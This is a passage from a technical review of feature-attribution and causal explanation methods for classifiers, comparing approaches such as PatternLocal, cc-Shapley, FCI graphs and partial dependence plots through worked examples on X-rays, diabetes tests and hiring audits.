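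As a practical compromise, Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that are associated with Y and that a conventional method also scores. This leaves only the marker for the X-ray classifier and only X₁ in Example B.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend the idea to neural networks by estimating a pattern at each node. In the 8 by 8 benchmark, their explanations of single images closely matched their average explanation, even when the image hardly showed the pattern. The researchers suspected that the statistics of the training data outweighed the details of the image.

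*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal, a method for explaining nonlinear classifiers. It first fits a simple linear model to the classifier around one input, as LIME does. It then takes real data near that input and measures how each feature varies with the simple model's output. The method uses this output instead of the true label because using the true label would explain the task, not the model. PatternLocal is a leading alternative to explaining f alone, but it still follows O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' rule about explaining Ŷ.

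Their small example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

The label is positive if the signals have the same sign, so a perfect classifier checks the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Near any input, the weights of the linear approximation satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x₃ with the approximation is the variance of d times this sum, so it is zero. This calculation uses covariances from the full dataset, which change somewhat when nearby points are given more weight. In simulations, PatternLocal's score for x₃ was almost zero, while LIME and the gradient gave x₃ substantial importance.

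On the nonlinear XAI-TRIS tasks, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods, but simple edge detectors did as well or better when the shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise. PatternLocal also located artificial lesions in brain scans better than LIME in the examples shown. The researchers tuned every method's settings against the known answers, which someone explaining a real classifier would not have. PatternLocal also needs enough comparable data near each input and works best if images are aligned, as medical scans often are.

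### When no single feature is informative

The example with two signals shows a problem with the statistical association property itself. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is associated with the label on its own, because the label depends on whether the signals agree. PatternLocal scores both features, which is sensible, but the property as stated rules this out.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. Their example, the product of two fair coins marked 0 and 1, does not quite show this, because each coin alone is associated with the product. A label that is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match does show it, because neither coin alone is associated with that label.

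Their main example concerns a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The blood glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate eaten and Y = 1 if the patient has diabetes, which 15% of patients do. With the average intake of 60, a reading of 125 implies about a 3% chance of diabetes. With no breakfast, the same reading implies a chance above 99%. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, and a careless reader could conclude that it protects against diabetes.

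Martin and Haufe change how the other features enter the calculation. For a feature Xⱼ and a set S of other features, they use

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

and average over the sets S as Shapley values do. They observe the feature of interest but intervene on the others. Setting G cuts the arrows into it from C and Y, so C no longer reveals anything about Y and scores zero. The breakfast still counts towards the score of G, because knowing C makes the reading more informative.

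In a second simulation, a high body mass index was associated with a higher risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values gave it a negative score. The new method gave it a positive score. The method's formula uses the true label and no classifier, so it explains the disease but cannot show what a particular classifier does. It also requires a known causal graph and two fitted models for each combination of a feature and a set of other features.

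### Editing an input and changing the world

Haufe and colleagues write that interventions on X₂ in Example B "would not even affect the model output". Yet f = X₁ + X₂, so raising X₂ by 2 and leaving X₁ alone raises the output by 2. Both claims are correct because they concern different interventions. Suppose that an object has Y = 1 and X₂ = 3:

| | X₁ | X₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original object | −2 | 3 | 1 |
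| Input X₂ edited to 5 | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Real feature X₂ changed to 5 | −4 | 5 | 1 |

Editing the input X₂ doesn't change the object itself. Changing the object's real feature X₂ also changes X₁, and the effects of the two changes on the output cancel. Janzing and colleagues avoid confusing real features with inputs by drawing them as separate nodes. In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, the real feature X₂ is causally irrelevant to the output, but the input X₂ is not.

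Wilming and colleagues object in their benchmark paper that correlated features cannot be manipulated independently. That is true of the object in Example B, but the features in the data that reach the classifier can change independently. If the sensor for X₂ breaks and always reads 0, the output becomes Y − X₂ and the predictions are wrong. An engineer who wants to anticipate this fault needs to know how the output responds to the input. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output can help with debugging.

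The cancellation also depends on the arrow from X₂ to X₁. In Example A, the features share noise but neither affects the other. Shielding the second sensor from the noise would change X₂ but not X₁, so even this real-world intervention would change the output. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that interventions can affect the output in Example A, though not in ways that track changes in Y.

Adding causal arrows among the features does not remove the suppressor's score either. If all averages are zero in Example B, the marginal Shapley value of X₂ is x₂ and the causal Shapley value of Heskes and colleagues is x₂/2. The causal value is nonzero because, in half of the joining orders, X₁ is already fixed when X₂ joins, so X₁ does not change in response. Martin and Haufe find the same problem in the breakfast example, where causal Shapley values still give carbohydrates a negative score.

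### A protected attribute in a hiring model

Haufe and colleagues apply their argument to a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex or race. The weight may mean that the model uses the attribute as evidence about job performance, or that it removes the attribute's influence from another feature.

Suppose that ability Y is independent of group membership A, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A biased test scores members of group 1 ten points too low, so the score is T = Y − 10A. A model that predicts T + 10A recovers ability exactly. If an auditor changes the group entry from 1 to 0 and keeps the test score, the prediction falls by ten points. The model depends on the protected attribute, so a rule against any such dependence would forbid it.

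But if the same applicant had belonged to group 0, the test score would have been ten points higher and the prediction would not have changed. If the attribute were deleted, the model would predict T and underrate everyone in group 1. An auditor who knows only that the attribute has a large weight cannot tell whether deleting it would remove a bias or create one.

This supports the claim that an audit needs facts about how the data arose. It does not show that the audit should explain Y instead of Ŷ, because the question is still whether group membership changes the prediction. A second model that predicts T − 10A would double the test's penalty. Group membership is independent of ability in both cases, so a strict application of the statistical association property would give it zero importance in both models. The suggested compromise would also drop it from both explanations. Pattern distinguishes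 the models because it uses the covariance between group membership and the prediction, which is 0 for the fair model and −5 for the unfair one. For the unfair model, it therefore gives a nonzero score to a feature that is independent of the true label, which violates the property.

The true label matters when the auditor asks whether the correction is the right size. A model that added fifteen points would favour group 1, but the auditor would need evidence about the applicants' real ability or the test's real bias to find that out.

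### More than one correct explanation

Haufe and colleagues accept that "explanation" can have several meanings, each with its own standard of correctness. They want researchers to find out what users need to know, define that need formally and only then design a method. They concede that nobody can formally prove that such a definition captures what users meant, so they recommend agreeing on the definition with people from several disciplines and professions.

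One of their own examples is a developer who wants to find and remove unused features. The developer needs a list of every input that f depends on, including suppressors, because a model without X₂ in Example B could no longer recover Y.

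## Functional or merely statistical structure

The hospital in the X-ray example could check whether its classifier responds to opacities by looking through old films. The classifier outputs 1 for 80% of the films that show an opacity and for 20% of those that don't. The mutual information between the opacity O and the prediction Ŷ is

I(O; Ŷ) = 1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits.

But adding an opacity to a film or removing one never changes the prediction. If we set O to either value in every film, the classifier still outputs 1 for half of them, so the information flow from O to Ŷ is 0.

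O'Shaughnessy and colleagues require the graph to represent functional structure so that a correlation like this one isn't mistaken for an effect. Their rule doesn't include a way to check whether a graph satisfies it, and the available evidence differs from arrow to arrow.

### Graphs that fit the same data

Suppose an analyst has a record of O, the hospital marker M and Ŷ for every film, and considers two graphs. The chain O → M → Ŷ factorizes the joint distribution as p(o) p(m | o) p(ŷ | m), and the fork O ← M → Ŷ factorizes it as p(m) p(o | m) p(ŷ | m). These are two ways of writing the same distribution, so the graphs fit the record equally well, however many films it contains.

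The chain and the fork give different results when we set O. In the chain, adding an opacity makes the marker more likely to be 1, so the probability of a positive prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.8. In the fork, setting O cuts the arrow from M and does not affect the marker, so the probability stays at 0.5.

A third graph, O ← H → M → Ŷ, includes the hospital H and fits the same record. The table shows how much changing the first variable from 0 to 1 raises the probability that the second variable is 1.

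| Graph | Effect of O on Ŷ | Effect of M on O | Effect of M on Ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| O → M → Ŷ | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| O ← M → Ŷ | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| O ← H → M → Ŷ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the graph with the hospital gets all three effects right. The fork correctly implies that the opacity does not affect the prediction, but it also implies that stamping a different marker on a film would change whether the film shows an opacity. A graph can therefore be reliable for one intervention and wrong for another. Kaddour and colleagues point out that we can test the independences a graph implies against data, but passing the test doesn't show that the graph will remain valid when someone intervenes on a variable.

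An interventional score is no protection against a false graph. Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, score how far a set of variables C explains an outcome by

1 − log P(ŷ | do(C)) / log P(ŷ).

The score is 1 if fixing the variables in C makes the outcome certain and 0 if it makes no difference. It uses interventions instead of conditioning so that an effect never receives credit that belongs to its cause. For a film with O = M = Ŷ = 1, the marker scores 1 and the opacity scores 0. Conditioning on the opacity would give it a score of 1 − log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.68. But an analyst who believed the chain was correct would also get 0.68 from the interventional formula, because the chain implies that P(Ŷ = 1 | do(O = 1)) is 0.8.

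### The evidence for each arrow

The arrow from the input X to Ŷ has the best support, because an analyst can test it by running the classifier. Sani and colleagues add that it makes no difference whether we observe a complete image or create it. Observing and intervening differ only when we ask about part of the image, such as the opacity, because other parts vary with it.

Oesterle and colleagues call the graph from inputs to output a trivial one-layer graph, and contrast it with the difficulty of discovering a causal graph from data. Other arrows need other evidence:

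| Arrow | Basis | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Input to prediction | The classifier's program | Change the input and run the classifier |
| Latent factor to generated input | The generator's program | Change the factor and run the generator |
| Latent factor to real input | Assumption that the generator resembles the real process | Experiment on the real process |
| One feature to another | Expert opinion or an estimate from data | Experiment on real objects |

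Estimating arrows among features usually requires assuming that there are no hidden confounders and that the Markov condition and faithfulness hold. The Markov condition requires every variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Faithfulness requires every independence in the data to reflect the structure of the graph and not a coincidence, such as two effects cancelling. Kaddour and colleagues warn that such assumptions may be difficult or impossible to verify from data alone. Experts who supply a concept graph rely instead on background knowledge, which may also be wrong.

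### Independent factors and correlated features

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues avoid having to draw arrows among features by learning factors that are independent by design. Independent factors can still control correlated features, though. Let α be a fair coin toss and β a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose the generator sets

M = α, and O = 1 if β < 0.2 + 0.6α, otherwise 0.

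The generated films have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. The classifier outputs M, so the information flow to Ŷ is 1 bit from α and zero from β. No other map could do better on fidelity or influence.

A user of the method would hold β fixed and change α from 0 to 1. The marker and the prediction both change. In the 60% of images where β is between 0.2 and 0.8, the opacity appears too. A viewer who sees one of these sequences cannot tell whether the classifier uses the marker or the opacity.

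The factors in this example are not artificial, because α plays the same role as H in the structural causal model of the X-ray example, and β plays the same role as the noise term ε. Changing α shows correctly how the film and the prediction would differ if the patient came from the other hospital. That is a real causal effect, but it doesn't show which part of the film the classifier uses.

The training objective also doesn't determine what else changes with α. In the generator it selected earlier, where the opacity agrees with α in 80% of films, changing α changes the opacity in every image. Other generators with the same score would change it in anywhere from 60% to 100% of images. Restamping a real film, by contrast, never changes the opacity.

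The fidelity term penalises the generator one might hope for, in which α controls only the marker and β only the opacity. Because α and β are independent, the marker and the opacity would also be independent, and they would disagree in half of the generated films, compared with only a fifth of the real ones.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove a version of this for continuous factors. A representation is disentangled if each learned factor corresponds to one true factor, and entangled if the learned factors mix them. Suppose the true factors are correlated, the model draws its own factors independently, and a smooth, reversible transformation connects the two sets. The model can then match the data distribution perfectly only if its factors are entangled. For example, foot length and body height are correlated,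 so a model with independent factors may represent both with a single "size" factor.

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to measure how much harder it is to separate two properties in a model's learned factors when those properties are correlated. They used simple images whose true properties they knew and made pairs of those properties correlate. On one set of images, the average entanglement score, which is higher when properties are harder to separate, was 0.08 for object size and viewing angle when the two were uncorrelated and 0.38 when they were strongly correlated. The score for typical uncorrelated pairs stayed near 0.09. The increases on two other image sets were smaller, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20, and models could still separate weakly correlated properties.

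Two remedies helped, but both required extra information. Labels for the two correlated properties in 100 images were enough to lower the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one property often produced perfect separation, even under strong correlation. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) proposes a weaker requirement, that groups of factors be independent given the correlated attributes. This avoids the conflict with the data, but someone has to identify those attributes.

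The 2020 method still partly works despite entanglement. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues wanted to separate what is relevant to the classifier from what is not, rather than find factors that each match one meaningful feature, and the example does assign all the influence to α. But the user sees a sequence of pictures, and in most of them an irrelevant feature also changes.

### Editing one feature at a time

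The noncausal factor can resolve the ambiguity in this small example. If we hold α at 1 and raise β past 0.8, the opacity disappears while the marker and the prediction stay the same. A viewer who examines both factors can therefore work out that the classifier ignores the opacity.

This becomes harder as the correlation grows. If the opacity and the marker agreed in 99% of films, changing α would change both in at least 98% of images. In the corresponding version of either generator, β would change the opacity only within 1% of the end of its range, where a user might never look. If the opacity and the marker always agreed, β would never change the opacity.

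The direct solution is to edit O and M separately. Adding an opacity leaves the output unchanged whether the marker is 0 or 1, and changing the marker flips the output whether or not there is an opacity. Sani and colleagues describe two audits that used this kind of evidence. In one, researchers compared photographs of the same skin lesions with and without violet highlighting, and found that the highlighting strongly affected whether a commercial classifier classified a lesion as cancerous. In the other, Google's image-labelling service gave a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand the label "gun". After someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige, the label changed to "monocular".

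Editing features separately has the same drawbacks as other methods that rely on named concepts. An auditor who has not thought of hospital markers will not edit them, and an effusion in a lung is much harder to edit cleanly than a stamp in the corner of a film. If the features interact, there are 2ᵈ combinations to try for d features that are each present or absent.

Editing can also produce the unrealistic inputs that critics of marginal Shapley values object to. This isn't a serious problem in the X-ray example, where one film in five has an opacity or the marker but not both. Even where such combinations never occur, a program may be able to generate them. Träuble and colleagues found that one model trained on strongly correlated properties could reconstruct images with combinations it had never seen.

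### What unlabelled data can identify

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), shows that no method is guaranteed to recover the true factors from unlabelled data, even if those factors are independent.

Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and that they produce the data. Define

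z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The new factors are also independent and standard normal, and they contain the same information. A generator that first converts them back to z₁ and z₂ will produce the same data. But if z₁ is colour and z₂ is size, changing either new factor alone changes both colour and size. No amount of unlabelled data can show which pair is the real one.

Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. In each alternative, every new factor depends on every old one. The theorem concerns arbitrary datasets and models, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real data may have additional structure and that some models may naturally find the right factors. The theorem rules out a guarantee of finding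 them without assumptions about both the model and the data.

The accompanying experiments suggest that these assumptions are hard to get right by luck. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven image collections. The settings and the random starting point seemed to matter more than the method. They found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels for the true factors.

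The theorem does not apply directly to the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, which also uses the classifier's probabilities. These help separate α from β but do not determine the individual factors within α. If there are two causal factors, mixing them as in the formula above changes neither their joint mutual information with Ŷ nor the generated data. The autoencoder's design may favour one version, but that is not evidence about the data or the classifier. The result for α as a whole is also weaker than it looks, since the X-ray example shows that what changes along with α depends on how the generator uses β.

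### What more recent methods require

In causal representation learning, researchers try to recover hidden causal variables from data such as images. Kaddour and colleagues divide this task into finding the variables, the arrows among them and the mechanism behind each variable. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that exact recovery is generally impossible without assumptions, so researchers prove recovery up to some harmless ambiguity. In the best case, each learned variable is a relabelled and rescaled version of one true variable. Recovery up to blocks is weaker because it matches groups of learned variables to groups of true ones but may mix the variables within a group.

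Many of these proofs rely on data from interventions. Squires and colleagues showed in 2023 that one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough if both the causal relations and the map from hidden variables to data are linear. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) notes that this many interventions are also necessary in the worst case. Later results allow more general maps but require other assumptions or more data. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) cites a proof that does not restrict the map to polynomials but requires observational data and two interventions per variable, each of which cuts the arrows into that variable.

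In the X-ray example, one such intervention would be to stamp markers on films at random. The marker and the opacity would then be independent, and a generator that tied them together would no longer fit the data. A hospital could do this, but only before taking the X-rays and only if it already suspected the marker.

A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes without cutting the arrows into it, and it identifies less than an intervention that cuts them. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) reviews a result showing that one soft intervention per variable reveals which variables are ancestors of which, but not every direct arrow. Each recovered variable may also be a mixture of the true variable and its ancestors. An explanation that used such a mixture could attribute a cause's influence to one of its effects.

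The most recent results rely on differences that arise without a designed experiment, such as those between hospitals or years. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) does not need interventions on single variables or restrict the map to a particular formula. If the causal mechanisms change enough between environments, the method recovers the whole graph, though each variable may still be mixed with some of its neighbours in the graph. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a related result for linear models with normally distributed noise, which recovers the variables up to order and scale. It requires rich variation and a reference condition in which the hidden variables don't influence one another. Changes between environments help only if the model limits what may change. If the relation between the hidden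 variables and the pixels could also vary arbitrarily between hospitals, comparing them would identify nothing.

Many of these theorems also assume unlimited data. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) analyses learning from finite samples and few environments, but its results still require interventions that are varied enough and cover the hidden variables. A classifier's developers may have many images but no record of any intervention, and then none of the guarantees that rely on interventions applies.

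### A test with coloured lights

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested whether three methods work on real measurements for which the correct answer is known. They used a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Five settings determined each picture: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The methods had to recover these settings from the pictures, and two of them were also given other information.

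The first method used 60,000 pictures, including 10,000 from an intervention on each setting. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the true settings, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was 0.89 on pictures from a noise-free simulation of the same tunnel, so Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the real pictures. The graphs the method produced from the real pictures varied greatly between runs.

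The second method compared the pictures with readings from other sensors. It recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even when the other sensor measured an angle almost perfectly. The third used sequences of pictures and a record of which setting changed at each step. It failed on both real and simulated data.

An ordinary network trained with labels could recover all five settings from the pictures, so the pictures did contain the necessary information. For the second and third methods, Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that a different network design or more data would have helped. Their test also cannot show whether the methods make realistic assumptions about causal relations in nature, because the researchers chose the relations among the settings. Still, the tunnel is much simpler than the process that produces a chest X-ray, and a hospital would not have the true settings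 needed to detect a failure.

### Learning a graph that includes the prediction

Sani and colleagues avoid the problem of hidden factors by starting with features that people have already named. They record the classifier's prediction, Ŷ, for each image and use the FCI algorithm to learn a graph over the features and Ŷ. FCI starts by connecting every pair of variables. It deletes the connection between two variables if they are independent given some of the others, then uses the pattern of independence to work out which way the remaining arrows can point. The analyst specifies in advance that Ŷ cannot cause any feature.

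FCI allows for hidden confounders, so it produces a graph with several kinds of connection between a feature Z and the prediction:

- Z → Ŷ means that the feature is a cause, possibly through other variables.
- Z ↔ Ŷ means that a hidden common cause links them and the feature is not a cause.
- Z ∘→ Ŷ means that the feature is a cause, that there is a hidden confounder, or both.

The method assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness, and that no feature determines another. The graph is reliable only if there are also enough images for the independence tests.

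In the X-ray example, we let the classifier depart from the marker at random in a few films, because an exact copy would violate faithfulness. The opacity and the prediction are correlated but become independent once we know the marker, so FCI deletes the connection between them. It keeps the opacity connected to the marker and the marker connected to the prediction, but it cannot determine the direction between the opacity and the marker. The result therefore allows both the chain in which the opacity affects the prediction and the fork in which it has no effect, and it identifies the marker as only a possible cause of the prediction.

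Background knowledge can settle whether M causes Ŷ. Suppose the analyst assumes that neither M nor O causes the other, so only a hidden common cause can link them. If a hidden common cause also linked M and Ŷ, M would be a collider, and knowing M would make O and Ŷ dependent. In the data, O and Ŷ are independent given M, so M must be a cause of Ŷ and O is not. Sani and colleagues allow analysts to add such assumptions, and stress that the strength of the conclusions depends on the assumptions made.

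Sani and colleagues first tested the method on 5,000 synthetic images of bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles raised the probability that the label was 1. Rectangles had no effect on the label but appeared more often with circles. A neural network learned to predict the label with 81% accuracy. The researchers then left circles out of the list of features, to imitate an analyst who overlooks an important feature. FCI correctly classed vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction and linked rectangles to it only through a hidden common cause, a sign that something was missing from the list. The test assumes that the network's predictions had the same causes as the true labels. The researchers could have checked this directly by adding rectangles to images and running the network.

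The second experiment used 3,538 photographs of birds in nine groups, with 26 features such as wing shape and throat colour. The classifier was 87% accurate. The researchers repeated the analysis on 50 random resamples to see which connections were stable. Wing shape and wing pattern appeared most consistently as causes or possible causes. LIME and SHAP highlighted parts of the bird but could not distinguish the shape of a wing from its pattern, since both occupy the same pixels.

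The chest X-ray experiment is less convincing. It used 120 films with pneumonia and 119 without, and the classifier was 75% accurate on 50 test films. Of seven findings, collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and effusion most often appeared as possible causes of the prediction. Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because these conditions are relevant to pneumonia. But they had chosen comparison films whose reports recorded no findings. Any finding therefore identified a film as a pneumonia case, and a common finding could predict the classifier's output for that reason alone. Versions of these graphs can represent such selection effects, but Sani and colleagues left the effects out.

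They acknowledge that nobody knows the true graph for the birds or the lungs, and suggest checking the results with realistic edited images, such as an X-ray altered to show an effusion. They also tried to replace the human annotations with automatically extracted features, but none of the available techniques suited the task. Unlike editing, the method needs only a record of predictions, so an auditor could use it when a classifier's owner refuses to let anyone run the classifier on new images.

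## Explaining the prediction or the true label

If the hospital asks which feature of a film matters most, the answer depends on whether it wants to explain the disease Y or the classifier's output Ŷ.

| Measure | Opacity O | Hospital marker M |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the true label Y | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Mutual information with the prediction Ŷ | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| Information flow to the prediction Ŷ | 0 | 1 bit |

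Ranking the features by their association with the disease puts the opacity first. A radiologist would hope to see that ranking and might approve the classifier because of it, even though the classifier ignores opacities. The ranking doesn't use the classifier's predictions, so it would be the same for any classifier, including one that reads the opacity and is always right.

The mistake would matter when the classifier is used. Within either hospital, every film carries the same marker, so the classifier gives every patient the same answer. At a new hospital that stamped its markers at random, accuracy would fall from 80% to 50%. A reader could foresee both problems from the ranking by influence on Ŷ.

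However, that ranking would mislead a medical researcher looking for signs of the disease, who would conclude that the marker was the best sign and the opacity was worthless. Suppressor variables can mislead in a similar way, because they influence the prediction without being related to the disease.

### A tumour that the classifier missed

Kelly and colleagues show a brain scan containing a tumour that a human annotator outlined. A classifier labelled the scan "no tumor". A doctor who asks why the classifier missed the tumour needs an explanation of the prediction. The features that are associated with real tumours would explain why a good classifier should have predicted "tumor", but not why this one didn't.

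Their method makes small edits to a scan to flip the classifier's label. They tested it on every scan that the classifier had labelled negative, whether or not the label was correct, because a doctor using the method would not yet know. The more successful of its two main versions flipped the label for 85% of the brain scans while keeping the visual difference within a set limit.

The true label is still useful here, because without it nobody would know that the classifier had made a mistake, and the doctor wouldn't know which prediction to investigate. A correct prediction may need investigating too, since the X-ray classifier is right about 80% of films for a bad reason.

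### Three tests of Shapley values

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right explanation depends on the application. They describe marginal Shapley values as true to the model and conditional ones as true to the data.

Conditional values still divide up the classifier's output, though, so they don't explain the true label. They can rank features in a different order from how closely those features are related to the label. In the X-ray example, they ranked the marker above the opacity, although the opacity is much more closely related to the disease.

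Chen and colleagues study linear models, where the effect of correlation is easy to see. One of their examples is

f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃,

where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1). The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. Now let x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, with x₁ independent of both. Knowing that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₃ to ρ, so x₂ alone is worth 2 + 3ρ. Similarly, x₃ alone is worth 3 + 2ρ, and the two together are worth 5. The conditional score of x₂ is therefore

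φ₂ = ½(2 + 3ρ) + ½[5 − (3 + 2ρ)] = 2 + ρ/2,

and the score of x₃ is 3 − ρ/2. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2.5, even though the function gives x₃ more weight.

The same sharing can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues used records of 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years. Their linear model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The marginal score for body mass index was zero. When they included it among the features to score, the conditional method gave it some of the credit and gave the other features less.

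Like Frye and colleagues, Chen and colleagues think such scores can help detect a model that infers a protected attribute from other features. They add that checking correlations directly could also identify the features that stand in for the attribute.

For their second test, they trained a logistic regression model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average value. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

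The marginal ranking was almost certain to do best on this test. In a linear model of the log odds, replacing a feature with its mean lowers the log odds by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value, so replacing the features with the largest values first lowers the log odds as fast as possible. The test confirms that marginal scores describe the model, but it doesn't measure whether the changes would make an applicant more likely to repay a loan.

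In the third test, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated each patient's response to a drug. The response was the sum of the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. Ranking by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking by marginal ones at each position in the list. Both did better than a random order.

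A lasso model tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If it selects the wrong one, the gene that affects the response has a marginal score of zero, but its conditional score may be nonzero. However, the conditional method also gives nonzero scores to correlated genes that have no effect on the response. The method is useful for choosing which genes to test in a laboratory, but it cannot replace the test.

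This test favours rankings that explain the data, just as the loan test favours those that explain the model. Chen and colleagues scored the rankings against the genes that produced the response, not the genes that the lasso model used. Scoring against the lasso's coefficients would have favoured the marginal ranking.

They also tried replacing the model instead of the explanation method, using an elastic net, a linear model that tends to spread weight across correlated features. Marginal scores for the elastic net recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores for the lasso, and did about as well as the lasso's conditional scores. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. A researcher can therefore learn about the data from a faithful explanation of a model, provided that the model suits that purpose.

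Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, which would make the marginal and conditional scores agree. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' latent factors are independent, but a single factor can still change several features of a picture at once.

People outside a company sometimes cannot run its model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, train a neural network on synthetic datasets to estimate feature scores from only a table of inputs and predictions. They argue that being true to the data is the only coherent aim without access to the model, because different models can make the same predictions on a dataset but have different Shapley values. For example, if the opacity and the marker always agreed, nobody could tell from the predictions which one the classifier used. The scores are still about Ŷ, but they describe what is likely given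 similar datasets, so an auditor could not use them to prove what a particular model does.

### When a model's effects describe the world

Under some conditions, one calculation can answer both questions. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, found these conditions for partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one or more features. The height of the plot at x_S is

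E[f(x_S, X_C)],

where C contains all the features outside S. This is the same marginal expectation that Janzing and colleagues derived from an intervention on the inputs.

It also has the same form as the back-door adjustment formula, which Judea Pearl introduced for estimating causal effects from observed data:

E[Y | do(x_S)] = ∫ E[Y | x_S, x_C] dP(x_C).

If f(x) equals E[Y | x], the right-hand side is the partial dependence plot. The plot then shows the effect of X_S on the true label, provided that X_C meets the back-door criterion:

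1. No variable in X_C is an effect of X_S, direct or indirect.
2. X_C blocks every path between X_S and Y that starts with an arrow into X_S. Such paths can make X_S and Y correlate without X_S affecting Y.

The criterion fails for the opacity in the X-ray example. A perfect classifier would set Ŷ = O, and its plot would rise from 0 to 1 as the opacity appeared. The path between O and Y is the arrow from the disease to the opacity, so it contains no variable that could block it. The plot correctly describes the classifier, but the opacity has no effect on the disease.

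Zhao and Hastie's study of cars illustrates the first condition. They used data on 398 models from 1970 to 1982 to study how a car's country of origin affects its fuel economy. American cars had engines more than twice as large, on average, as European and Japanese ones. Japanese cars were much more economical than American cars, but the difference was far smaller when the researchers held engine size and the other features fixed. In their graph, origin affects engine size, so holding engine size fixed leaves out part of origin's total effect on fuel economy.

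Even when the criterion seems to hold, the conclusion depends on judgement. Zhao and Hastie used three kinds of model to study air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that pollution did not affect the other predictors, and that those predictors blocked all the back-door paths. In their plots, prices seemed insensitive to pollution until it reached a fairly high level, and then fell. They leave open whether pollution or an unmeasured confounder caused the fall, and recommend following up such plots with experiments or carefully designed observational studies.

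An effect may also stop being correct once people act on the model. Zhao and Hastie recall a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The hospital had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If doctors sent them home because of the low prediction, the patients would lose the treatment that had kept their risk low.

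### Effects that identify direct causes

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask when a feature's effect on a model shows that the feature is a direct cause of the true label. They measure the effect of a binary feature by changing it from 0 to 1 in every record, keeping the other features the same, and averaging the change in the prediction.

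A nonzero average identifies a direct cause of the label Y if the model matches the true probabilities exactly, no relevant variable is missing and no feature is an effect of Y. By the Markov condition, changing a feature that is not a direct cause then does not change the true probability of Y, so the prediction does not change either.

Cheng and colleagues also claim the converse, that every direct cause has a nonzero average effect if the data satisfy faithfulness. This is not quite right, because effects can cancel. Suppose Y is 1 with probability 0.9 when X₁ and X₂ differ, and with probability 0.1 when they match. X₁ is 1 in a third of cases, and X₂ is 1 in 90% of those cases and 30% of the rest, so X₂ is 1 in half of all cases. Changing X₁ from 0 to 1 raises the probability that Y is 1 by 0.8 in half the cases and lowers it by 0.8 in the other half. The average effect is zero, even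 though X₁ is a direct cause and the data satisfy faithfulness. Checking individual records would reveal the effect of X₁.

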